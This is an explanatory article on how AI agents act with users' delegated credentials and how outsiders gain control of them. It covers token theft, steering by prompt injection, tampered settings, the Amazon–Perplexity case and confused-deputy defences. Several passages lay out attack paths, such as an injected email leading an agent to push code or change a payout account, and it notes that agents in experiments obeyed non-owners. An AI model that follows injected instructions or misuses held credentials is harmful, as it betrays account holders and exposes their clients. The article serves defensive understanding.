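# Who controls AI agents that hold users' credentials, and how outsiders take control

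## How AI agents come to act with other people's accounts

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on outside systems. It may respond to a request by searching a mailbox, editing a file, pushing code to a shared repository or paying for something, whereas a chatbot replies with text. Most of this work happens inside someone's account, and mail and code hosts require proof that the sender of a request has the right to make it. People therefore give their agents keys, tokens and logged-in browsers, and the agents act in their name.

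The *account holder* is the person or organisation whose accounts the agent uses. The *deployer*, who may also be the account holder, configures and runs the agent. The *model provider* is the company that serves the language model. A *service* is any outside system, such as a mail host, that accepts the agent's credentials. The *agent software* is the program around the model that holds the settings, runs the tools and makes the network connections. A *delegated credential* is a key or token that lets the agent act in an account holder's name.

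To a service, an AI agent is much like any other client application, with the same need to log in and the same limits on what it may access, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025). South sees the novelty in how the agent learns what the user wants. Older software acts on a button click or a completed form, which leaves a clear record of the request, whereas an agent has to work out its task from a loose instruction, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

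### One assistant, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a freelance web developer runs an AI assistant on her laptop. It reads her Google mail, pushes code to a client's GitHub repository, and makes model calls with an API key billed to her card. She is both the account holder and the deployer. The client owns the repository and added her as an outside collaborator, but may not know the assistant exists. She tells the assistant to fix the bug the client wrote about.

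1. The agent software sends her instruction to the model provider, with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. Her API key travels with the request, so that the provider knows whom to bill.
2. The model returns a structured request: search the mailbox for the client's latest message. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* has it.
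3. The agent software takes the search terms out of that request, attaches the stored token for her mailbox and sends the search to Google.
4. Google checks that the token is valid and covers mail, then returns the messages.
5. The agent software adds the messages to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which proposes the next call.

The round repeats until the model stops making tool calls. After a few rounds, the assistant has edited a file and run the tests, and the agent software runs the command to push the change, using her GitHub token. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes much the same exchange for OpenAI's models. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own machines, and the developer's program receives only the result.

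The credential is first used at step 3. The model doesn't need it, because it works from a description of each tool and the result of each call. Google receives a valid token and a search request, but no copy of the conversation that led to them.

Trouble can start at step 5, because the agent's context now contains the client's email alongside the freelancer's own instruction. An email from anyone else who knows her address would end up there too. *Prompt injection* is text that someone places where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) traces the difficulty to how agents decide what to do. In a conventional system, the programmer fixes the sequence of calls in code and keeps untrusted data apart from it. An agent instead composes each call as it goes, using a context that mixes instructions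 with whatever it has just read.

In practice, the model and the credential are also less separate than the five steps suggest. Some users paste keys into the chat, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) advises deployers to detect and block. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many development frameworks guide developers to store API keys unencrypted in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. An agent that can run shell commands can usually print these settings or open the file where a token is stored. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that coding agents mostly inherit whatever credentials are already on the developer's machine, where the model, the programs it launches and any malware on the machine can read them.

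### Keys, tokens and cookies

The freelancer's assistant could log in to her mail with her password. Applications used to work this way, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems it caused. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and it got far more access to the account than it needed. To shut out one application, the user had to change the password, which shut out all the others too.

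With OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, the freelancer gives the assistant her consent instead of her password. The assistant opens a browser window at Google, where she logs in, reads what access the assistant is requesting and agrees to it. Her recorded consent is the *OAuth grant*. Google then issues a code, which the agent software exchanges for two tokens. The software sends the *access token* with every request to the mailbox, but this token soon expires. The software then presents the *refresh token* to Google's authorization server, a separate system from the mailbox, and receives a new access token. The freelancer does not need to be present for this, so the assistant can work through the night.

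Google limits what a user consents to by attaching a *scope* to each access token. The scope specifies which data and operations the token covers, so a token for the calendar can't be used to read the address book. The freelancer can let the assistant read mail without letting it send any. Read access still gives the assistant considerable power, because *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* includes one-time passwords sent by email among the credentials an agent may come across.

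Other credentials involve fewer steps. The table shows the usual pattern for each. The GitHub terms come from GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* and the Google terms from Google Cloud's *Token types*. Other services set their own terms.

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The model provider or other service, at the customer's request | Usually until someone cancels it by hand | Environment variable or settings file |
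| Personal access token | The code host, when the user creates one in her settings | A term she picks, or no end date; GitHub removes it after a year without use | Settings file, environment variable or password store |
| OAuth access token | The service's authorization server, after consent | One hour for a Google user token | Memory or token file of the agent software |
| OAuth refresh token | The same server | At Google, generally until the user withdraws consent | Token file or password store |
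| Session cookie | The website, at login | Hours to months, as the website chooses | Browser profile |
| SSH key | The user generates a pair and gives the service the public half | No built-in end date | File in the home directory |
| Cloud identity | The cloud provider, to the machine or program | One hour by default for a Google Cloud agent token | The agent software fetches a token when it needs one |

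Most of these credentials work for whoever has them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a *bearer token* as one that any party in possession can use. A bound token also requires the client to prove that it is the rightful owner, as Google Cloud explains. An SSH key works differently because the client never sends the private half to the service, but a thief who copies an unprotected key file can still log in as its owner.

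Google's refresh tokens are nominally bound to one application, since the authorization server accepts a token only together with that application's ID and, for most applications, a secret. But a program on a laptop carries the secret in its code, where anyone with a copy of the program can find it, and Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* assumes that such programs cannot keep secrets. The binding therefore adds very little protection for an assistant like the freelancer's. The IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a working draft from the body that maintains OAuth, notes that the original standard sets no limit on how long refresh tokens last and calls them only "typically long-lasting". Many authorization servers have since shortened the term. Google does so for applications that a developer has registered but left in testing, whose refresh tokens generally expire after seven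 days. A home-made assistant could well fall under that rule.

GitHub's personal access tokens have a different weakness. The newer, fine-grained kind can be limited to a single repository, but outside collaborators like the freelancer cannot use it for an organisation's repositories. She has to create the older "classic" kind, which GitHub warns will reach every repository she has access to, in every organisation, along with her personal ones. The token she made for one client's code therefore also gives access to her other clients' code. A client can forbid classic tokens by policy, but that would block her assistant's token. GitHub removes only unused tokens, so if an assistant pushes code every week, a token with no end date stays valid for as long as the assistant runs.

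API keys have even fewer settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates static keys as coarse in scope and notes that they cannot carry a purpose or a time limit. An agent that uses a browser instead of a service's API relies on session cookies. The browser is already logged in, so the agent faces no consent screen or scope limits and can do nearly anything the user could do in it. South regards this as a break with the whole existing model of authorization.

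Cloud identity comes closest to a credential designed for programs. An agent in a data centre requests a token from its host, and on Google Cloud the deployer can have that token bound to a certificate, so that a copied token is useless on its own. However, nobody can cancel a Google Cloud agent token before it expires.

Netwrix, a security company, examined 14 popular AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux and found that they mostly store credentials in plain text, in predictable files under the user's home directory. This is one vendor's inspection, and storage varies even within a single product. According to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps its tokens in the encrypted Keychain on a Mac but in a plain-text file on Linux. Only the file's owner can read it, which keeps out other users of the computer but not programs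 that the owner runs.

### Tools and instructions from third parties

Few deployers write every tool themselves. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting the two. It may run on the same laptop as the agent or on a company's remote machines, and it often holds credentials of its own. If the freelancer connected her mailbox through an MCP server, the server would keep her refresh token, and the assistant would hold only any credential the server requires from its callers. The first version of the protocol had no authentication. South reports that the protocol's developers have since settled on OAuth for the link between agent and server, but that the link from the server to GitHub or another service still often depends on how each developer sets it up.

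A *skill* is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task such as preparing invoices. It usually needs no credential of its own, because the agent that loads it already has some. Both kinds of add-on bring another author's code or text into the loop described above, alongside the account holder's credentials.

### Outside control and its four forms

Zhou and Zhang use *authority* for the resources someone may access and the effects they may produce, and *grant* for the part of that authority a user passes to an agent under stated conditions. They distinguish both from what the agent's tools make possible, which can be much more. *Outside control* is the ability to decide, without the account holder's permission, how the agent's authority is used. This control can be partial or brief, and a single push to the client's repository would be enough.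 An assistant that misreads a message and deletes the wrong files is not under outside control, because no outsider chose the result.

An outsider can get this control by *copying a credential*. If he copies the freelancer's GitHub token, he can use it from his own computer without the assistant. Even if she switches the assistant off, he can still access the client's code until somebody revokes the token.

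*Steering the agent* means getting it to misuse its credentials without stealing them. For example, an outsider sends an email containing a prompt injection, and the assistant pushes the change he wants to GitHub from the user's usual laptop with her usual token. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. Replacing the token would not help her, because the assistant would use the new one in the same way.

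An outsider can also take control by *replacing the agent's code or settings*, either in the agent software itself or in an MCP server or skill that it loads. Changing one address in a settings file may be enough to send every model call, with the user's API key and the text of her mail, to a machine the outsider runs.

*Taking over the machine or service that runs the agent* gives an attacker the most control, because he can then read what the agent software reads and do any of the other three. People disagree about how far a developer should guard against this. Silverfort, a security company, reported that code running under the user's own login could read Claude Code's stored token on Mac. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* says that Silverfort called this a design flaw but stopped short of calling it a vulnerability, and that Anthropic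 closed the report as informative within 19 minutes. Silverfort's better argument is that Anthropic is inconsistent, because its desktop application already makes the user confirm her identity before it releases the same kind of secret. Such a prompt would stop a malicious install script that runs once and grabs what it can, but it would probably do less against an intruder who stays on the machine and waits for her to approve.

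One of the four forms often leads to another. An outsider who steers an agent with shell access may have it print a token, then copy the token. If the token is for publishing software, he can use it to replace the code that other people's agents run. The forms are still worth distinguishing because the account holder has to end each one differently.

A thief may also steal the freelancer's API key just to sell model calls on her account to strangers until she notices the bill. This is called *token jacking* or LLMjacking. It differs from controlling her assistant, though it may begin with the theft of the same file.

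## Who has authority over an agent, by design and in law

The account holder's permission separates legitimate control from outside control, but other parties usually have power over the agent too. The freelancer set up her assistant herself, but its *publisher*, the company or person that wrote its software, can change that software. Her model provider can stop serving the model, and Google and GitHub can refuse the assistant's requests. The table lists each party's usual powers.

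| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Withdraw an OAuth grant, delete a token or change a password; instruct the agent, if the deployer lets her | Undo what a service has already carried out; inspect or stop an agent that someone else runs |
| Deployer | Write standing instructions, choose the model and tools, change settings, stop the program | Give the agent more access than its credentials carry; guarantee that the model obeys; cancel a copied token, unless the deployer also controls the account |
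| Publisher of the agent software | Push an update that changes how the program handles instructions and keys; withdraw its own application's registration with a service | Update copies whose deployers refuse updates; cancel a user's personal access token |
| Model provider | Train the model to refuse; change or withdraw the model; cut off an API key | Revoke a mailbox or code-host token; run a tool on the deployer's machine unless the agent software carries out the call |
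| Service | Revoke tokens, refuse requests, suspend the account, block a client it recognises | See the instructions behind a request; switch the agent off; reliably tell a browser agent from its user if the agent does not identify itself |

The freelancer fills two of these roles, so she can stop her assistant and cancel its tokens. If an office agent reads a whole staff's mail, the employer can stop the program, but only the individual employee, an administrator or the mail host can cancel its tokens. The model provider can do even less. If Anthropic closed the freelancer's account, her assistant would have no model to work with, but her GitHub token would still give access to the client's repository.

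The publisher's power is easy to overlook because the publisher can use it without the freelancer doing anything. If automatic updates are on, code the publisher releases one day may run with her tokens the next morning. Her client has no power over the assistant and can only remove her as a collaborator, which shuts out both her and the assistant.

### How model providers rank instructions

A model provider also tries to determine, through training, whose instructions the model will follow. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the *Model Spec*. The December 2025 version puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then rules that OpenAI can set through system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Default guidelines come last, and any of these parties can change them. Tool results, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction it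 finds in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow that instruction.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three *principals*, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, though an operator may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Documents and tool outputs are not principals. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not simply carry them out, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when it decides what to do for its principals.

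Both companies therefore rank the client's email below the freelancer's own request. But she asked the assistant to fix the bug the client wrote about, so part of the email now describes her task. The assistant has to judge which parts of the email she has authorized it to act on. These presumably include "the total on the invoice page is wrong" but not "send me the code you wrote for your other clients".

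Neither ranking gives the account holder a rank for owning the account. A person's rank depends on her role in the conversation, and the user of a shop's support agent may be a stranger to the shop. Someone who gets into the freelancer's chat window has a user's rank, and someone who edits her settings file may get the deployer's. The model has little information to distinguish either person from the freelancer.

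Models are trained to follow these rankings but do not always do so, and in several experiments agents obeyed people who did not own them. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that guardrails in a prompt cannot reliably stop prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They want software outside the model to check every action against a fixed policy.

### Acting as the user, or on the user's behalf

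A service has to decide whether an agent may take a given action for a given user at that moment. South points out that it must therefore authenticate both the agent software and the user who delegated the task. Many agents prove only the user's identity, which is called *impersonation*. A browser agent, for example, has to buy things "as you", in the words of the security blog Educated Guesswork. Under *delegation*, the agent has its own identity, and its credential shows whom it is acting for.

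The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) shows how to record the difference. The agent software sends the authorization server one token representing the user and another representing the agent. If the server's policy allows the pairing, it issues a new token with two entries, or *claims*. The "sub" (subject) claim names the user, and the "act" (actor) claim names the agent. An impersonation token has only the "sub" claim. Here is how a push by the freelancer's assistant could look under each kind of token, if her code host supported both.

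| | Token that names only the user | Token that names user and agent |
|---|---|---|
| "sub" | The freelancer | The freelancer |
| "act" | Absent | Her assistant, installation 17 |
| Log entry at 02:14 | The freelancer pushed a change | Installation 17 pushed a change for the freelancer |
| What an investigator learns | Someone used her access | Someone used the access she gave installation 17 |

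Real logs usually also include a network address, and often the ID of an OAuth application. That ID may distinguish the assistant from the freelancer's ordinary browser, but it may be the same for everyone who uses the product. If the assistant uses a session cookie, the service might not receive an application ID at all.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions it needs. Their proposed credential carries the agent's identity and properties, the limits on its task and a cryptographic signature. They object that under present controls a user can write a strict prompt and a deployer can block certain websites, but neither limit is communicated to the service.

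One of their examples is a doctor's AI assistant that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the assistant as a human doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The assistant handles only text, so it makes its recommendation without the video and includes a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. No attacker is involved, and the portal could have requested a human review if the credential had stated that the assistant handles only text.

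Ibrahim and Li also reject impersonation, but they doubt that tokens are expressive enough. A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while an agent may devise actions that nobody listed in advance or pass part of the job to another agent. They borrow from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty to a delegate, who performs it for a third party. They treat each delegation as a set of conditions to test whenever it is used. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network, or edit proposals but not budgets. The system would allow a request only if the employee's own permissions allow it and the delegation and its scope are valid at that moment. An agent further down the chain could receive narrower authority but never wider.

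Token exchange can record a chain of delegation by placing one "act" claim inside another. But under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on the main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. South finds no widely used protocol for an agent shared by a team whose members have different permissions.

None of this identifies the person who chose the action. If an outsider steered the assistant, the log would still show installation 17 acting for the freelancer. It would show the same if a thief copied the assistant's token and used it, unless the token were bound to the freelancer's machine. Delegation does let the investigator see which access to cancel, and the freelancer could cut off the assistant without locking herself out.

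Agent vendors may have a commercial reason not to make their agents identifiable to services, because a service that can recognise an agent can also block it.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called a *user-agent string*. A distinctive one would have let Amazon spot and block the assistant, but Perplexity declined to have Comet send one, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025.

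Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue, and on California's counterpart. Both laws concern access to a computer without permission, and two parties could claim the right to give that permission here. The customer owns the shopping account and had asked for help with it, while Amazon owns the servers, and its terms required AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Amazon said that Comet entered customers' logged-in accounts and that Amazon could not tell the assistant from a human shopper. According to Ballard Spahr's (2026) summary, Amazon also said that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop and was routing private account information to its own servers.

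Perplexity replied that only its customers accessed Amazon. In its appeal brief, the company compared the agent to a person visiting the store with a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

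Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On her reading, the customer's consent was not enough. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold.

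On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the court traced the movement of data. The browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for the next step, and the browser sends the result to Amazon. Perplexity's machines never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was using the assistant to gain access. It also found that the assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the statute applies to persons.

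The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They noted that Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The appeals court therefore did not decide whose permission counts. Ten years earlier, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. Ropes & Gray points out that the court had assumed in that case that Power Ventures itself was accessing Facebook's servers. In the Comet case, the court examined the same assumption about Perplexity and rejected it, so Perplexity needed no one's permission under the CFAA.

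A vendor whose own computers contact the site could therefore lose. The freelancer's assistant contacts GitHub from her own laptop, as Comet contacts Amazon from its user's computer. But if she connects her mailbox through an MCP server on a vendor's machines, the vendor's computers contact Google directly, and the August ruling gives that vendor much less support. It seems odd that where a program runs should decide whether its maker is a hacker. Law professor Eric Goldman raises a related doubt in his comments below McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster prevailed over a company that, as he understands it, supplied ticket brokers with buying software and helped them run it. He wonders whether, under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster's only remedy would have been against the brokers.

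The customers may also be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that the clauses on agents are addressed to those users, not to third parties such as Perplexity. A customer who uses the assistant to shop on Amazon may therefore be breaking a contract that Perplexity is not a party to.

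Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued before Chesney. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. The block did not require a court order. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both the complaint and the block as resting on contract law. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's refusal to take part. It also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses credentials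 from secure storage without seeing them.

On 1 December 2026, Judge Chesney dismissed parts of Amazon's amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026) reported in May, before the appeal ruling, that Chesney had set a trial for 27 September 2027.

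### Who answers for a hijacked agent

Everyone in the Amazon case agreed that the customer had asked for the purchase, but no legitimate user asks for what a hijacked agent does. No reported decision appears to settle who bears the loss when an outsider controls the agent. Even for ordinary use, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, as quoted by McCarthy.

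Agency law helps less than its name suggests, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the freelancer is responsible for her assistant's ordinary work, including its mistakes, much as she would be for a script she wrote. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers, but no outsider had tampered with that chatbot.

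Suppose an outsider orders goods in the freelancer's name. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, programs can form contracts even if no human reviews the terms. An electronic record binds her if it was her act, which the seller may prove by showing that a security procedure worked. If the outsider copied her token and ordered from his own computer, she can argue that neither she nor her program placed the order. If he steered her assistant into ordering, the seller has a stronger case because the order came from her laptop with her valid token.

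The seller might also argue *apparent authority*, which binds a principal who has led others to reasonably believe that someone may act for her. A court could rule either way, because the user connected the assistant to the account but never vouched for the outsider.

Payment rules raise the same difficulty. For US consumer bank accounts, Regulation E limits a customer's loss from a transfer that someone else started without her actual authority and that did not benefit her. This protection generally does not cover transfers by someone she gave the means of access to, until she tells the bank that person is no longer authorized. If a thief steers her agent into paying his invoice, the thief chose the payment, but the agent made it with credentials she provided.

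Computer-misuse law applies fairly easily to a thief who copies a token, because he enters the account himself. Steering is harder to fit under the CFAA after the August ruling. The connection still comes from the freelancer's laptop, as it came from the customers' browsers in the Amazon case, but the outsider controls the tool. A court would probably find a way to apply the statute to him, because Congress wrote it to stop hacking and the August ruling is confined to its own facts.

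Other provisions may fit the outsider better. A separate CFAA offence covers anyone who knowingly transmits code or a command and so intentionally causes damage without authorization. That could apply to an email that makes an agent wipe a repository, though perhaps not to one that makes it quietly forward mail. California's statute also covers anyone who causes the access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader still, covering anyone who makes a computer perform any function, intending to secure access they know they have no right to.

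The freelancer is unlikely to be guilty of hacking, because the CFAA requires intent. Her client could still sue her for carelessness, perhaps for leaving an assistant running overnight with a token for every repository she could access. The standard of reasonable care with an agent is unsettled, and the August ruling expressly left tort claims alone. She may also recover little from her suppliers. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts with AI suppliers if an agent goes rogue.

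In any of these disputes, the freelancer would first have to show that an outsider controlled the agent, and a log that contains only her name and a valid token is evidence against her.

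## Why a service may not notice that an agent has been taken over

Such a log looks ordinary because a service checks whether a credential permits a request, and an outsider can do a lot of harm with permitted requests. Norm Hardy named this problem long before AI agents existed, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of how a company lost its billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

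About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

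Hardy could find no good check to add to the compiler. It couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to the system directory either, since someone with proper access might want the output there. Blocking one file name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

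He traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It ran with both the customer's permissions, intended for debugging output, and Tymshare's directory permission, intended for statistics. It could not specify to the operating system which of these a given request relied on. The compiler also received a file's name separately from the permission to write to it, so a customer could name a file that the compiler had permission to write to but the customer did not.

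Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it. Lecture slides from UT Austin, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a modern version in which a small launcher program with limited authority opens the debug file, then passes the open file to the compiler.

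### From a file name to an email

The freelancer's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over her mail and code, but the instructions it follows may come from her or from anyone who can email her.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three toolkits for building agents. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a test with mock payment tools, LangChain was given a prepared model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change because the tool was permitted and the account number was well formed. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the model in such a design supplies both the action and the only evidence that anyone authorized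 it.

Capabilities would help here up to a point. If the assistant received a token for one repository at the start of each job, an injected email could not make it push code to another client's repository. Some recent designs go further. *DelegateGuard* (2026), for example, also ties each capability to a purpose and a set of permitted destinations. But the outsider may want to change the same repository that the job requires.

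*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack, even in a very small programming language. They can stop an attacker who explicitly names the target, as Tymshare's customer did, but they can fail when the attacker's input only influences which of its own capabilities the deputy uses. For example, a compiler might overwrite one of two files of its own, depending on the customer's answer to a yes-or-no question. The customer then chooses which file is overwritten without passing a reference to either.

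An injected email seems closer to this second case, because it gives the assistant no new access but changes how the assistant uses the access it has. Rajani and colleagues could make capabilities sufficient only by restricting programs so severely that the language became useless for almost any practical purpose. They instead propose provenance tracking, which follows the influence of an outsider's input through the program. This is harder in an agent because any call may depend on anything in the context, so a strict tracker would probably flag everything the assistant did after opening the client's email.

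### Why a model cannot keep data and commands apart

Hardy's compiler treated the text it received only as a file name, but a language model can treat text supplied as data as an instruction. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the client's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to treat it that way, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email.

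David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do. One rule he likes is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would suit the freelancer, whose assistant could still push to a client's repository while handling that client's email, but couldn't open anyone else's code. While handling a stranger's email, it couldn't open or push to any of the clients' repositories. But the rule depends on knowing who really wrote each email, and a search that returned messages from ten people would leave the assistant with hardly any privileges.

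*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect separation of data from commands might not be enough to stop these attacks. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Separating data from commands doesn't help the agent decide whether the approval is real. If the agent ignores all such claims, it will delay genuine refunds, but accepting them all would mean paying refunds based on forged approvals.

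Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether the text itself offers any clue by generating 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed some authority for the request, such as a company policy that had already cleared the assistant to reply, and the other did not. Two of Meta's prompt-injection classifiers, which saw only the emails, told the versions apart about as well as chance.

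They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot verify the claim. An agent that could look up the approval in the expenses system would catch a forgery, but somebody would have to build a look-up for each kind of claim. This remedy fits Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information that influences an agent's decision and information that grants it authority. The email would then be a reason to check for an approval, but would not count as one.

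### What the service can and cannot check

A service is worse placed than the agent to judge whether an action is secure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this always depends on context, which includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, its memory, the state of the outside systems, who has logged in, and who may access what. The same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage. GitHub, for example, does not receive the conversation behind a command, so it has little basis for telling the two apart.

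Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. An instruction on a recipe website to bake at 350°F is therefore not an attack on a cooking assistant. (They reserve "confused deputy" for an agent that gives a logged-in user access that the user lacks, which is narrower than Hardy's sense.) The definition is hard to apply even with the whole context. In another of their examples, text on a recipe site specifies which payment card the assistant should use. They call this a violation, but they also say that the payment serves the shopping task, and the source check in their final formula passes any action that serves the task.

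A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so it doesn't identify the program using it. If a thief copies the freelancer's mail token, his requests to Google carry the same valid token as her assistant's. Google may still notice an unfamiliar network address or an unusual hour, but these clues are weaker for agents, because an assistant in a data centre may change its address often and work all night.

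Binding the token to a key on the freelancer's laptop would stop this thief, who has the token but not the key. It would not stop an outsider who steers the assistant, because the agent software would still attach the right token, sign with the right key and send the request from the usual address. If the token also identifies the agent, that information would be correct too. The service can use these checks to identify the program that sent the request, but not who decided what the request should be.

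This gap matters less for human users. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that outsiders have to use social engineering to manipulate an employee, and that organisations train their staff against it. But anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer the agent. People also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas current models sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

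The service can then detect a takeover only by noticing unusual behaviour. GitHub could slow down an assistant that suddenly copied every repository it could reach, but one plausible change to a client's payment page would look like the work the freelancer does every week.

### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the worst case. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask how much he can then do. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and they are mainly interested in systems where one agent passes work to others. Their eight requirements are:

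1. Cryptographic proof traces every agent's authority back to a human's grant.
2. An agent that delegates can narrow the authority it passes on, but never widen it.
3. Each credential works only for the program that received it.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. A revocation promptly reaches every point where software checks access.
7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to a chain of delegation.
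8. Software outside the model decides what the agent may do.

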